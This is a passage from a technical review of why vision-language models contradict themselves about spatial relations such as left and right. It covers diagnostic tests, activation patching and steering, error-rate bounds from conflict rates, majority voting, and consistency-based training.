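Some models accept both "The mug is to the left of the box" and "The mug is to the right of the box" as true. If such a model answers correctly when asked to choose between "left" and "right", it can identify where the objects are and is probably ignoring the word "left" or "right" in the statements.

Thube (2025), in *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models*, asked models whether a statement about a photograph was true or false, then replaced its relation word with the opposite and asked again. The study compared generative VLMs (LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-chat), which write their answers, with contrastive encoders (CLIP and SigLIP). Contrastive encoders turn an image and a sentence into separate lists of numbers, and are trained to make the two lists similar when the sentence matches the image. They produce only a similarity score, so they can't write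 "true" or "false".

| Model | Kind | Verdict changed with the relation word | 95% interval | False statements accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Generative | 1.2% | 0.2% to 6.4% | 78% |
| Qwen-VL-chat | Generative | 3.1% | 0.9% to 9.9% | 75% |
| CLIP | Contrastive | 57.1% | 44.1% to 69.4% | 12% |
| SigLIP | Contrastive | 68.2% | 55.6% to 78.9% | 8% |

The last column comes from a separate set of plainly false statements, some about colours or missing objects. LLaVA rejected 22% of these, so it didn't say "true" to everything, but a strong tendency to agree could explain much of its result. To distinguish this tendency from overlooking the relation, a tester can add statements about objects that aren't in the picture. A model that rejects "The lamp is to the left of the box" when there is no lamp, but accepts both directions for the mug, is responding to the objects and overlooking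 the relation.

The contrast with the encoders is weaker than it looks. Thube counted the statement with the higher similarity score as the encoder's choice. An encoder therefore can't accept two opposite statements, and its result may measure how often it picked the true one. If so, guessing would give 50%, which is inside CLIP's interval. The samples also seem small, since LLaVA's interval fits a single changed verdict in 84 pairs.

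Thube tried telling the generative models to answer only from the image, to answer "yes" or "no", and to reason first, but none of these reliably solved the problem. The paper attributes the problem to instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests and can reward agreement. That is plausible, but the generative models and the encoders also differ in design and did different tasks. Comparing one model before and after instruction tuning would test this explanation more directly.

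Mirroring the photograph can confirm the diagnosis. If the answer changes when the photograph is mirrored but not when the relation word is reversed, the model is using the picture but not the word. The study of VLMs by Schmalfuss and colleagues found a similar contrast, with far more answers changing when two photographs were swapped than when "closer" became "farther". The two changes should be made separately, because making both leaves the correct answer the same, and a model that ignores both will pass.

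### Confusion over target and reference

A model will say "left" to both relation-choice questions if it always locates the mug, whichever object the question asks about, or if it always says "left". A tester can tell these two cases apart by swapping the objects in the picture without changing the question. Only the model that locates the mug will then change its answer.

Song and colleagues tested VLMs on the What'sUp photographs, swapping the objects either in the question or in the picture. LLaVA-1.6-Mistral got both answers right in 81.03% of pairs with the question swap and 78.31% with the picture swap. If confusion over roles were its main problem, it should have done clearly worse on the question swap. All ten VLMs in the study did slightly worse on the picture swap, perhaps because they could misread the second photograph. LLaVA's 78.31% is also close to the 78.9% that independent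 errors would produce at its accuracy of 88.85% (0.8885²).

Cui and colleagues took the left/right and up/down questions that their three models got wrong and swapped the two objects in each question. The answer stayed the same in 64% to 93% of cases, depending on the model and the relation. Confusing the two objects' roles would explain this, but so would giving the same answer regardless of the question or failing to locate the objects.

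They also point out that a model might ignore the reference and report where the target is in the picture. If the mug and the box were both in the left half, such a model would say "left" whether it was asked about the mug or the box, and if both were in the right half, it would say "right" each time. With one object in each half, it would answer both questions correctly. Repeating the test in all three arrangements would therefore reveal this error.

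Changing the word order can also help identify the cause. "Relative to the box, is the mug on the left or right?" has the same target as "Is the mug to the left or right of the box?" but names the reference first. A model that treats the first object named as the target will get the first question wrong and the second right.

### Tracing the two objects inside a model

With access to a model's internal calculations, researchers can test whether it distinguishes target from reference at all. A VLM splits its input into tokens, which are pieces of words or small patches of the image, and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a long list of numbers that the next layer uses. Song and colleagues studied these with a method called activation patching. Applied to the mug and the box, it works like this:

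1. Choose two inputs with opposite correct answers, such as a picture with the mug on the left and one with the mug on the right, both with the question "Is the mug to the left or right of the box?"
2. Run the model on both inputs and save the activations.
3. Run the model on the second input again, but at one layer replace the activations of certain tokens with those saved from the first.
4. Check whether the model now prefers "left", the correct answer for the first picture.
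5. Repeat with other tokens and layers.

If replacing a model's activations changes its answer, those activations carried information that can determine the answer. The experiments used LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B. When the objects swapped places in the picture, replacing the image tokens had the most effect in the early and middle layers. In the middle layers, replacing the words that name the two objects in the question also had an effect. In the late layers, the last token before the answer had the most effect. This suggests that information about position passes from the image to the object names and then to the answer.

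To check the middle step, they estimated how the activation of an object's name differs depending on whether the object is on the left or the right. They then swapped this difference between the two names without changing the picture. At the most effective layer, this reversed 75.0% of LLaVA's answers, 93.8% of InternVL's and 87.5% of Pixtral's.

When the objects were swapped in the question instead, the object names and the last token again had large effects, but the image tokens had almost none. This was inevitable because the image comes before the question and each token can draw only on earlier ones, so the image activations are the same in both runs.

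The patching experiments used only pairs that a model had answered correctly, so they show how these models reach correct answers. The cause of a wrong answer could be elsewhere.

Thube also used patching to make LLaVA-1.5 reject false statements it had accepted, and succeeded in about 23% of attempts. Thube attributes the fault to the model's cross-attention layers, which connect the text to the image in some models. But LLaVA-1.5 has no such layers, because its image and text tokens pass through the same layers, so that part of the explanation is doubtful.

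### Strengthening the difference between the roles

Song and colleagues also looked for a consistent difference between the activations of a target and those of a reference. For an object such as a blue square, they proceeded as follows:

1. They asked two questions about the same scene, one with the square as the target and one with it as the reference.
2. They subtracted the square's activation as the reference from its activation as the target.
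3. They did the same with questions that name the reference first, and averaged the two results so that word order wouldn't determine the difference.
4. They averaged over many objects and scenes.

The researchers call this average difference the role direction. It is a list of numbers that can be added to an activation or subtracted from it. The differences for individual objects closely resembled the average. To test whether the models use the role direction, the researchers subtracted it from the target's activation and added it to the reference's, which should blur the two roles. The models' preference for the correct answer fell more than it did after random changes of the same size.

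Steering does the reverse, adding the role direction to the target and subtracting it from the reference. The researchers chose the layer and strength on images of simple shapes, then used the same settings on What'sUp photographs. The models' weights didn't change. The table gives percentages before and after steering. The figures before steering differ from those above because this test used only part of What'sUp and both word orders.

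| Model and input | Accuracy | Both right, roles reversed in the question | Both right, objects swapped in the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6, image | 82.2 → 84.0 | 70.6 → 73.9 | 66.3 → 67.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6, description | 66.3 → 65.1 | 52.2 → 54.9 | 39.7 → 39.2 |
| InternVL3.5, image | 97.3 → 97.4 | 96.1 → 96.6 | 94.2 → 94.2 |
| InternVL3.5, description | 87.1 → 89.7 | 78.7 → 80.9 | 74.1 → 77.8 |
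| Pixtral, image | 83.5 → 85.0 | 69.1 → 72.3 | 67.3 → 70.5 |
| Pixtral, description | 77.0 → 81.9 | 57.8 → 65.7 | 54.7 → 64.1 |

The share of reversed-role question pairs with both answers correct rose in all six settings, and in the three language models that read the same descriptions without the rest of the VLM. It also rose in all nine settings on a second set of photographs, where the largest gain was from 49.2% to 62.4%.

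Weak separation of target and reference therefore seems to cause some contradictions, but the gains with images were small. After steering, LLaVA still failed on 26% of the role-reversed pairs. Steering also helped about as much when the objects traded places in the scene, at least for Pixtral. That test also requires a model to know which object the question is about, so the result doesn't rule out role confusion, but the gains could also come from a more general improvement.

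### A slip after correct reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the reasoning can be correct and the answer wrong. A model may write "The mug is in front of the box" and then answer "no" to "Is the box behind the mug?" In the opening table, this mistake produces the same answers as always giving the mug's position, even when the question asks about the box. To tell the two causes apart, a tester can read the reasoning and also ask the questions again with the model answering directly.

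*Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (Zhang, 2026) studied these slips in 15 open-weight VLMs and six closed ones. Most of the questions asked which of two overlapping shapes was in front. Each model answered once directly and once after reasoning.

In 3,014 cases across seven of the smaller open models, the direct answer was right and the answer after reasoning was wrong. In 57% of these cases, the last relation the model wrote before its conclusion was false, so the error came before the final step. In 24%, the relation was true but the answer was still wrong. In the other 20%, the model stated no relation before its conclusion.

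A converse question swaps both the objects and the relation word, which keeps the meaning the same. After a true relation, the models got 29.5% of converse questions wrong, compared with 2.4% of questions that restated the relation directly. Phi-3.5-Vision got 52.4% of the converse questions wrong, and InternVL3-8B got 46.5% wrong.

In those cases, the models chose for themselves what to write. Zhang also edited the reasoning to control what it said:

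1. Save the model's written reasoning and find the first sentence that says which shape is in front.
2. Replace that sentence with a true statement, such as "The circle is in front of the square, covering part of it." In other versions, use the reverse of the true statement or a neutral sentence about looking carefully at the image.
3. Delete the rest of the reasoning and let the model continue from the new sentence.
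4. Record the final answer.

Five of the six models tested were 14.3 to 34.9 percentage points more accurate with the true statement than when they answered directly. With the neutral sentence, accuracy stayed within 3.5 points of accuracy under ordinary reasoning, because the models made new mistakes as they continued.

Molmo-7B-D was the exception, with accuracy 12.3 points lower after the true statement than when it answered directly. It got 99.0% of questions right when they repeated the statement and 96.3% when they negated it, but only 17.1% when they asked for the converse. Guessing would give 50%, so the model was making the same mistake most of the time. A model would fail this way if it reversed its answer for the swapped objects but didn't reverse it back for the swapped relation word. Molmo's drop depended partly on the edit using "in front of", so its size may differ with other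 wordings.

Another test keeps the written reasoning fixed and changes the picture. Zhang mirrored 151 photographs with left/right questions and measured how often the answers changed to match, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always). Direct answers averaged 69.6 points across seven models. When the models were also given their own earlier reasoning, with the conclusion removed, the average fell to 3.4. It makes sense to follow correct reasoning, but the models also followed theirs when it was false. In 125 cases where the written relation was wrong for the original photograph, no model used the picture to correct it.

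Turning off the reasoning is therefore a useful check but not always a remedy. On SpinBench, reasoning made three small models much more consistent.

### Trouble with the scene itself

If the errors don't match the pattern of any other fault, the model may be misreading the picture. One sign is that errors cluster in certain scenes, such as crowded ones, regardless of the wording. Another is that the answers are consistent with each other but describe the wrong layout.

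A model can misread a scene consistently, as Qwen2.5-VL-3B did. When Zhang asked it directly which shape was closer, it chose the lower one 96.2% of the time. The lower object is often closer in photographs of a floor or table, but in this set of images the closer shape was the higher one half the time, and the model's accuracy was 52.4%. The set asked about both "in front of" and "behind", so the answers to the two wordings must nearly always have agreed. The error shows up only when the closer object is moved higher in the picture.

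A tester can also replace the picture with a written description. A model that answers well from the description but badly from the picture probably has trouble seeing the scene. The opposite result is less informative, because reading a description has its own difficulties. All ten VLMs that Song and colleagues tested did better with images.

A model that describes a scene falsely may still have taken in the true layout. Zhang trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict which shape was really in front from a model's activations at the point where it wrote the relation. The probe compared only cases with the same written relation, so that relation couldn't reveal the answer. In three models, the probe was right about 88% to 93% of the time. With a plain grey image, it was still right 69% to 78% of the time, so part of the information came from the earlier text. Pushing one model's activations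 in the direction the probe had found didn't improve the model's overall accuracy, which suggests that information can be present without much influence on the answer.

Cui and colleagues found that position information influences the answers of small VLMs. The part of a VLM that processes the image marks each patch with its position. When the researchers mirrored these marks without changing the picture, three models gave the same answers as they did for an actually mirrored picture on 84.3% to 93.2% of left/right questions. Shifting the marks by half the picture's width also changed most answers, so some of the effect may be simple disruption. The result still makes it unlikely that such models get left and right wrong because they lack position information.

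### Larger and closed models

These diagnoses come mostly from small open models. Song and colleagues traced activations in models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and Cui and colleagues used models with at most 8 billion. The two generative models in Thube's study date from 2023. Patching and steering also require access to activations, which companies don't normally provide for closed models.

Zhang's results suggest that stronger models rarely slip between the relation they write and their final answer. In Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model, reasoning turned a right answer into a wrong one in 150 cases. The model had written a false relation in nearly all of them and a true one in none, so its problem was in the relation it wrote. In the six closed models, the final answer matched the written relation at least 99% of the time, even on images that Zhang had deliberately made difficult.

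The closed models differed more when Zhang kept their reasoning fixed and swapped the two shapes in the picture. On the same 100-point scale, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 74.0, GPT-6-Astra 90.0 and Gemini-4-Argon 92.0, so they usually followed the new picture. Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4 scored between 1.3 and 4.1, so they almost always followed the old text. Zhang ran those three with their hidden reasoning turned off, while Claude and GPT usually reasoned again before answering, so the difference may come from the settings rather than the models.

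None of the four studies ran every check on the same model, so they don't show what share of contradictions each fault causes. They also don't explain the contradictions that Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna produced in *Seeking in Space* even with every photograph they needed. A tester could investigate those contradictions without access to the models' activations by asking each linked question in a separate conversation, with and without reasoning, and then repeating the questions with mirrored photographs.

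## What agreement and disagreement say about reliability

If a model contradicts itself about where the mug and the box are, at least one of its answers is wrong, and anyone can tell this without seeing the photograph. Compatible answers may still all be wrong, because the model may have the whole scene backwards. The rate of conflicts therefore sets a minimum on the model's error rate, but how strongly agreement indicates reliability depends on how the model makes its mistakes.

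### The minimum error rate

Suppose a tester asks N pairs of equivalent questions with two options each, and the model gives conflicting answers in a share d of the pairs. Every conflicting pair contains exactly one wrong answer, so at least dN of the 2N answers are wrong:

error rate ≥ d/2.

On SpinBench, Zhang and colleagues report an average agreement rate of 71.6% for symmetric pairs. The models' answers therefore conflicted in 28.4% of those pairs. At least one answer in each conflicting pair must be wrong, so at least 14.2% of the answers were wrong.

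Every conflicting pair also contains exactly one right answer, so the error rate can't exceed 1 − d/2. With 71.6% agreement, the error rate must lie between 14.2% and 85.8%. This range narrows as conflicts become more common, from 0–100% when no pairs conflict to exactly 50% when all of them do.

The true error rate equals the minimum only if the model never gets both versions wrong. For a model with a conflict rate d of 28.4%, the error rate would be (1 − √(1 − 2d))/2, or 17.1%, if the model did better than chance, the two wordings were equally hard, and its errors on them were independent. The true rate can be much higher if the model tends to get both wordings wrong in the same scenes. In *Seeking in Space*, Claude Opus 5.5's conflicts on perspective pairs implied a minimum error rate of about 8%, but the model got 28% of the perspective questions wrong.

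The minimum error rate is also an average across both wordings. A rate of 14.2% could mean 14.2% on each wording, or 28.4% on one and none on the other. A model that fails only on negated questions could still be right whenever a user asks without negation.

Sets of four variants can give a higher minimum error rate than pairs. If two answers put the mug on the left and two put it on the right, exactly half are wrong. Four of the six pairs in that set conflict, so the formula for pairs would give a minimum of only a third.

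When a question has more than two options, a conflict proves that at least one answer is wrong, but both may be wrong. The minimum of d/2 still holds, but the maximum doesn't.

If faulty rewording means that a share v of the pairs are not equivalent, both answers in those pairs could be correct even though they conflict. The minimum error rate then falls from d/2 to (d − v)/2. If 7% of pairs were faulty, SpinBench's minimum would fall from 14.2% to 10.7%.

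### How much agreement is worth

Agreement is good evidence of correctness when a model rarely gives the same wrong answer to both wordings of a question. For two-option questions, if the model's accuracy is a on each wording and its answers agree at rate A, the chance that an agreeing pair is right is (A + 2a − 1) / (2A). The table applies this formula to two imaginary models.

| Agreement rate | Chance that an agreeing pair is right, at 90% accuracy | The same at 60% accuracy |
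|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | 62.5% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 61.1% |
| 100% | 90% | 60% |

For a given accuracy, the more often a model agrees with itself, the weaker its agreement is as evidence that an answer is correct. If a model with 90% accuracy agrees with itself in only 80% of pairs, all its mistakes are in the conflicting pairs, so a user who discards those pairs is left with only correct answers. If it always agrees with itself, asking again doesn't help the user find the mistakes.

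Agreement also tends to be weaker evidence of correctness when a question has fewer possible answers. Two wrong answers to a left/right question always agree, while two wrong answers to "What is the man holding?" may well differ. If a model is 60% accurate, and its errors on the two wordings are unrelated and spread evenly over the wrong options, then answers that agree are right 69% of the time with two options, 87% with four, and more than 99% with a hundred. Evidence from open-ended questions will therefore tend to overstate how reliable agreement is for left/right questions.

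### Using agreement to decide when to answer

Most of the direct evidence comes from such open-ended questions. Khan and Fu (2024), in *Consistency and Uncertainty*, studied whether a VLM's answers to related questions could show when it should abstain. They wanted a method for models that are available only as a paid service, where users can't inspect the activations or retrain the model. It works like this:

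1. Ask the VLM a question about an image and record its answer.
2. Give the image and that answer to a small model trained to write questions.
3. Have the small model write up to five questions that should have the same answer.
4. Ask the VLM those questions and count how many times it repeats its original answer.
5. Accept the original answer if the count is high enough, and otherwise abstain.

They tested three VLMs: ALBEF and BLIP, which have about 200 million parameters each, and a version of BLIP-2 that uses an 11-billion-parameter language model. The questions came from VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs; OK-VQA, whose questions require outside knowledge; and AdVQA, whose questions people wrote to fool VLMs.

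Khan and Fu report how many questions a model could answer at various error rates. The table gives the ranges those results imply for BLIP.

| Questions | Error rate on all answers | Error rate when all five answers matched |
|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | over 14% | 8% to 9% |
| OK-VQA | over 45% | 40% to 45% |
| AdVQA | over 56% | 50% to 55% |

Agreement helped most on VQAv2, the dataset the researchers had used to train the question-writing model. The VQAv2 results for BLIP and ALBEF are identical in every digit, so one set is probably a copying error. On AdVQA, BLIP was wrong more than half the time even when it had repeated its answer five times.

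On OK-VQA, BLIP's own confidence indicated which answers were reliable better than matching answers did. About 40% of the questions had five matching answers, and the error rate on those questions was at least 40%. On the 40% of questions where BLIP was most confident, the error rate was about 30%.

Combining the two signals doesn't clearly help either. At a 20% error rate, BLIP could answer 44% of the OK-VQA questions with five matching answers, compared with 25% of all questions. That 44% is only about 18% of the whole dataset, so the combined rule answers fewer questions at the same error rate, although Khan and Fu treat the result as a gain. Checking for agreement is therefore most useful when a service doesn't provide confidence scores.

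The generated questions are also very loose rewordings, because the question writer receives the image and the answer but never the original question. For a picture of surfers and the answer "1", it produced both "how many people are in the picture?" and "what is white on the ground?" With the answer "left", it might produce a question about any object on the left. A different answer to such a question wouldn't contradict the original answer, so the method measures general reliability rather than logical consistency.

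A wrong answer can also affect the questions meant to check it. When Khan and Fu supplied the answer "unicorns" for the surfing picture, one of the generated questions was "what animals are painted on the surfboard?" Such a question could lead a VLM to repeat the mistake. Fixed templates, such as those for the mug and the box, avoid this problem because they don't depend on the model's answer.

### When consistency and accuracy come apart

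Later results show how often models keep a wrong answer when a question is reworded. *MM-R3* (Chou, Chandhok and colleagues, 2024) tested nine VLMs with open-ended questions. In one task, GPT-3.5 wrote three versions of each question about an infographic or photograph. In another, the researchers hid an object in a photograph with three different masks and asked what it was. They counted two answers as consistent if a language model rated their meanings as similar enough, and an answer as correct if it contained the expected word or phrase.

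| Model | Reworded questions: accuracy | Reworded questions: consistency | Hidden objects: accuracy | Hidden objects: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 25.1% | 48.2% | 27.9% | 82.4% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 36.3% | 55.3% | 20.1% | 30.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39.4% | 58.3% | 55.3% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4V | 50.2% | 55.3% | 32.5% | 34.4% |
| GPT-4o | 47.0% | 60.9% | 51.7% | 49.5% |

Chou and colleagues conclude that more accurate models aren't necessarily more consistent. Their results support this conclusion much more strongly for hidden objects than for reworded questions. Across all nine models, the correlation between accuracy and consistency works out at about 0.73 for reworded questions and 0.12 for hidden objects. Nine models are too few for a precise estimate, but BLIP-2 was the most consistent model on hidden objects despite being about half as accurate as Gemini.

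A likely reason is that a model can make a plausible guess about a hidden object and repeat it whatever the mask looks like. People did something similar in a small test with 100 photographs, where they were consistent 95% of the time and correct 66% of the time. The scoring exaggerates the gap, since it marks "baseball player" wrong when the expected answer is "person".

Chou and colleagues found that wrong answers to reworded questions agreed with each other between 28% (mPLUG-Owl2) and 47% (Gemini) of the time, compared with 37% to 61% for all answers. Wrong answers were less consistent, so disagreement is a useful warning, but many wrong answers stay the same when the question is reworded.

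With randomness turned off, BLIP-2 and LLaVA-1.5 always gave the same answer to an unchanged question, but their consistency fell to about 48% when the wording changed.

### Stable distances that are wrong

The clearest warning against trusting stable answers to spatial questions comes from a test that changes the view and keeps the wording fixed. In *Consistent Yet Wrong*, Bhat and Yamasaki (2026) asked VLMs to estimate the distance in metres between two marked regions, and repeated the question for 2 to 10 views of each pair. The true distance doesn't depend on the camera, so a model that measures it correctly should give the same answer each time. The test has 1,308 questions about 176 pairs of regions, from indoor and outdoor driving scenes.

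The table compares three VLMs with ZoeDepth, a model that estimates depth from an image and doesn't use language.

| Model | Average error | Share of questions given the model's favourite answer |
|---|---|---|
| ZoeDepth | 4.59 m | 1% |
| InternVL3-8B | 6.22 m | 19% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 6.42 m | 40% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 7.79 m | 56% |

LLaVA gave the same distance in more than half its answers, although the pairs of objects ranged from nearby household items to things along a road. This is a numerical version of giving a fixed answer regardless of the question. Moving the camera can't expose it, because the distance between the objects stays the same. A tester would have to change that distance, for example by moving the mug farther from the box.

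Bhat and Yamasaki measure consistency mainly by how concentrated a model's answers are across the whole test, which only indirectly measures whether its answers for one pair stay the same across views. Rounding also makes answers more concentrated, since a VLM may write "2 metres" where ZoeDepth calculates 2.13. The large average errors come mostly from outdoor scenes, where Qwen2-VL's error was 16.57 metres, compared with 1.03 metres in photographs of real rooms.

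Even so, the favourite answers recur often enough to show that a VLM can look stable without measuring the scene. The result doesn't show how these models would respond to reworded questions. A model could give the same distance from every angle and still contradict itself when asked which of two objects is closer.

### Answering from the viewer's side

SpinBench has a closer parallel to the mug-and-box test. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Molmo-7B mostly gave the viewer's answer to head-turn questions about the person's own left and right, and answered only 17% correctly. Two other models showed a weaker version of the same bias. InternVL3-38B answered 66% correctly from the viewer's perspective and 27% from the person's own, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B answered 64% and 26%.

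Gemini's score of 17% on a two-option question about the person's perspective is evidence that it can detect which way the head turned, since reversing every answer would make 83% correct. It gets the viewpoint wrong, and does so consistently enough that many rewordings would not change the answer. "Which way did they turn, from their own perspective?" and "From the person's own point of view, was the turn to the left or right?" would probably get the same wrong answer, and only a question that changes the viewpoint would reveal a conflict.

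Zhang and colleagues suggest that training data contain mostly descriptions from the viewer's position. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

Some smaller models made an equally regular mistake when the question included the layout. In one SpinBench task, models are told that a clamp is in front and a marker is behind, then asked which would appear closer from the back. The answer is the marker. Four models, including Gemma-3-4B and InternVL3-1B, got fewer than 10% of such questions right, probably because they repeated the order in the prompt. Seven other models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, got more than 95% right. A tester who compared only answers to paraphrases could have found both groups highly consistent.

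### Finding the wrong answer

When two answers conflict, the model's accuracy on each wording in other scenes can help identify the wrong one. Suppose a model gets 90% of plain questions and 70% of negated questions right, with unrelated errors. Out of 100 pairs, it would get only the plain question right in 27 and only the negated question right in 7. The plain answer would therefore be right in 27 of 34 conflicts, or 79%. If the model is equally accurate on both wordings, each answer is equally likely to be right.

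Another check is to give the model one of its own answers as text, without the photograph. If it said that the mug is to the left of the box, the tester can put that statement in a new conversation and ask where the box is relative to the mug. If the model answers "right", it can reverse the relation, so the conflict probably arose when it answered from the picture. If it answers "left", it has trouble with the reversal. The tester still has to look at the photograph to know which of the original answers was wrong.

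Researchers tried a version of this on Qwen3.5-27B in 2026, using images of objects built from coloured blocks. After they trained the model to count the blocks of each colour, it got every count right for 68.6% of the objects. The most common colours can be worked out from those counts, but when asked for them directly, the model was right only 35.0% of the time. When the researchers gave it its own counts as text, it was right 74.2% of the time.

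The most revealing cases are the objects for which every count was correct. For these, the model identified the most common colours 99.4% of the time from its written counts but only 40.8% of the time from the images. Because the counts were right, any direct answer that conflicted with them was wrong. The model could also draw the right conclusion from its written counts, so it evidently didn't use the same counts when it answered from the images.

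### Does inconsistency show a lack of understanding?

Zhang and colleagues argue that a model lacks genuine spatial understanding if it can't recognize that "A is left of B" and "B is right of A" mean the same thing. Liu and colleagues, who ran *Seeking in Space*, think inconsistency results from ordinary errors.

Liu and colleagues are right that a model can't be inconsistent without making errors. Much of the correlation between accuracy and consistency on SpinBench follows from arithmetic, so it doesn't settle the matter.

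People would also fail Zhang and colleagues' standard if it were read strictly. Participants in their study got 81% of near/far questions right on average. If their errors were unrelated, they would contradict themselves in about 31% of pairs. The true figure could be lower, because some participants may have misread the question every time. Either way, few would conclude that people don't understand "near" and "far".

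Still, calling inconsistency a symptom leaves out useful information about where the errors fall. Of the two 90% accurate models compared earlier, the first got both questions wrong in ten scenes, probably because it misread those ten pictures. The second got one question right and one wrong in each of 20 scenes. Some of those right answers may be luck, but the wording may have caused its mistakes.

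Gemma-3-27B resembles the second model because it has more conflicts on SpinBench than unrelated errors would explain. The block-counting experiment is stronger evidence because the model gave incompatible answers even though it had the correct counts and could reason from them. Neither result fits the idea that conflicts come only from unrelated errors in perception.

Conflicting answers can come from different faults, so they don't establish a general lack of spatial understanding. A model may locate both objects correctly but overlook the word "not", or reason correctly but make a mistake in its last sentence. When a model's answers conflict more often than expected from its accuracy, a more defensible conclusion is that it isn't applying the same information reliably across wordings.

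Inferring understanding from consistent answers is weaker still. A model that always answers from the viewer's side can give consistent answers to every paraphrase and still get the person's left and right wrong. Chou and colleagues call consistency necessary but not sufficient for trust. It is a sensible aim for a system, but no model or person is perfectly consistent, so an occasional conflict doesn't prove that a model lacks understanding.

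### What a user can infer

When a model gives conflicting answers to a reworded question with two options, one answer must be wrong. Without further information, the user has no reason to prefer either, so it makes sense to look at the picture or measure the scene. The user can infer very little from one conflict about the model's error rate on other questions, because even an accurate model will sometimes contradict itself.

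A model's overall conflict rate sets a minimum for its error rate on the questions tested. If 10% of pairs conflict, at least 5% of the answers are wrong, and about 5.3% would be wrong if the errors were unrelated. This estimate applies only to similar scenes and wordings. The conflict rate also doesn't show which of two models is more accurate. A model with a 2% rate may be worse than one with 10% if it consistently reverses many scenes, because both answers in a pair are then wrong but agree.

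Even if a model's answers agree perfectly, a user still needs some known correct answers to compare them with. One checked answer per scene is enough, because a model that never contradicts itself gets both versions of a two-option question right or both wrong. If the model is right on all 59 of 59 randomly chosen scenes, the user can be 95% confident that it errs on fewer than about 5% of scenes of that kind.

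## Correcting and training models with reworded questions

A user who can't check the photograph can ask about the mug and the box in several ways and take a majority vote. Researchers have also used agreement between reworded questions to retrain models. Both methods can make answers more accurate, but they can also make answers more consistent without making them correct.

### Taking a majority vote

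To count the votes, the user translates each answer back to the original question. For example, "The box is to the right of the mug" counts as a vote for the mug being to the left of the box. The table shows how often the majority is right if the model is equally accurate on every version and its errors are independent.

| Accuracy on one version | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
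| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% |

Voting helps most when the model is already fairly accurate, and it does harm when the model is wrong more often than right.

Majority voting across reworded versions can't correct an error that all the versions share. Suppose a model is 80% accurate but reverses 15% of scenes whatever the wording, and its other errors are independent across versions. A vote of three then raises its accuracy to only 84%, and adding more versions can't raise it above 85%.

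A model that says "left" about both the mug and the box produces a tie, with one vote for each layout. Adding a third version breaks the tie, but the result then depends on which version the user added, not on the photograph. It is better to use an even number of versions, with the correct answer reversed in half of them, and to treat a tie as no answer. With four versions and independent errors, a model that is 80% accurate would tie on 15% of scenes and be right on 97% of the rest.

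*Test-Time Consistency in Vision Language Models* (Chou, Chandhok and colleagues, 2025) combined voting with a small amount of training on each question. The method collects a model's answers to several versions of a question and picks a consensus answer. It then adjusts the model's weights for a few steps to make that answer more likely for every version. Like steering along the role direction, this requires access to the model's internals, so it doesn't work on closed models. The tests used reworded questions and photographs redrawn in other styles, such as a mosaic.

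| Model and test | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT, reworded questions | 42.9% → 44.7% | 49.2% → 85.2% |
| Qwen2-VL, reworded questions | 66.7% → 72.1% | 65.8% → 93.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, restyled photographs | 17.6% → 18.7% | 55.3% → 91.9% |
| Qwen2-VL, restyled photographs | 21.1% → 22.6% | 61.7% → 99.1% |

After the adjustment, Qwen2-VL gave consistent answers about restyled photographs 99% of the time but was still wrong 77% of the time. Using agreement to decide which answers to trust would have worked less well than before, because nearly all the wrong answers were now consistent.

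### Rewarding answers that fit together

Uscidda and colleagues used reworded questions to train a model permanently. Their method is a form of reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's replies and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. Normally the score depends on the correct answer. Here it depends only on whether two answers fit together, which the known mapping between the questions determines. One round of training works like this:

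1. Take a photograph and a true/false question, such as whether the mug is to the left of the box.
2. Make a second version by applying a random selection of changes. The program can mirror, crop or recolour the photograph, swap the objects in the question, or replace the relation with its opposite.
3. Have the model write eight replies to each version.
4. Pair each reply to the original with a reply to the changed version. If the two answers fit together, both replies earn 1. Otherwise both earn 0.
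5. Adjust the weights so that replies with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

The fourth step doesn't specify which replies to pair. If the program pairs them at random, a model that guesses gets 1/2 on average, because two coin tosses fit any required pattern half the time.

Uscidda and colleagues instead choose the pairing with the lowest total reward. Suppose the two answers should differ, and a guessing model answers "true" five times out of eight to the original question and four times out of eight to the changed version. The program can form four pairs in which both answers are "true" and three in which both are "false". Only the remaining pair has different answers, so the model receives a reward of 1/8. A model that answers "true" all eight times to the original and "false" all eight times to the changed version receives the full reward, because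 the answers in every pair differ however they are matched.

If a model answers each version K times and replies "true" S times to one and S′ times to the other, the reward in this example is |S − S′|/K. For a guesser, S − S′ has a variance of K/2 and an average absolute value of about √(K/π), so the expected reward is about 1/√(πK). This is about 0.20 when K = 8 and shrinks as K grows.

This pairing still rewards a fixed answer. A model that always says "true" earns 1 when the answers should match and 0 when they should differ. The random changes make these cases about equally common, so it earns 1/2 on average. But it doesn't learn from those rewards, because all its replies to a question earn the same amount and none is above average.

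The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on indoor photographs, with separate training for left and right, depth, size and relative distance. They then tested each model on new indoor photographs and on driving scenes. The table gives average accuracy on the task each model was trained on.

| Model and test | Before training | Trained on consistency | Trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, indoor | 58.2% | 74.1% | 76.4% |
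| 7B, indoor | 63.4% | 76.8% | 79.6% |
| 7B, driving | 68.2% | 82.9% | 83.8% |

On indoor scenes, training without labels gave the 7B model 83% of the improvement that training with labels gave. Only a small part of this came from the choice of pairing, since random pairing reached 74.7%. One reason may be that training compares each reply with its group's average, so a guesser's 1/2 mostly adds noise rather than rewarding guessing.

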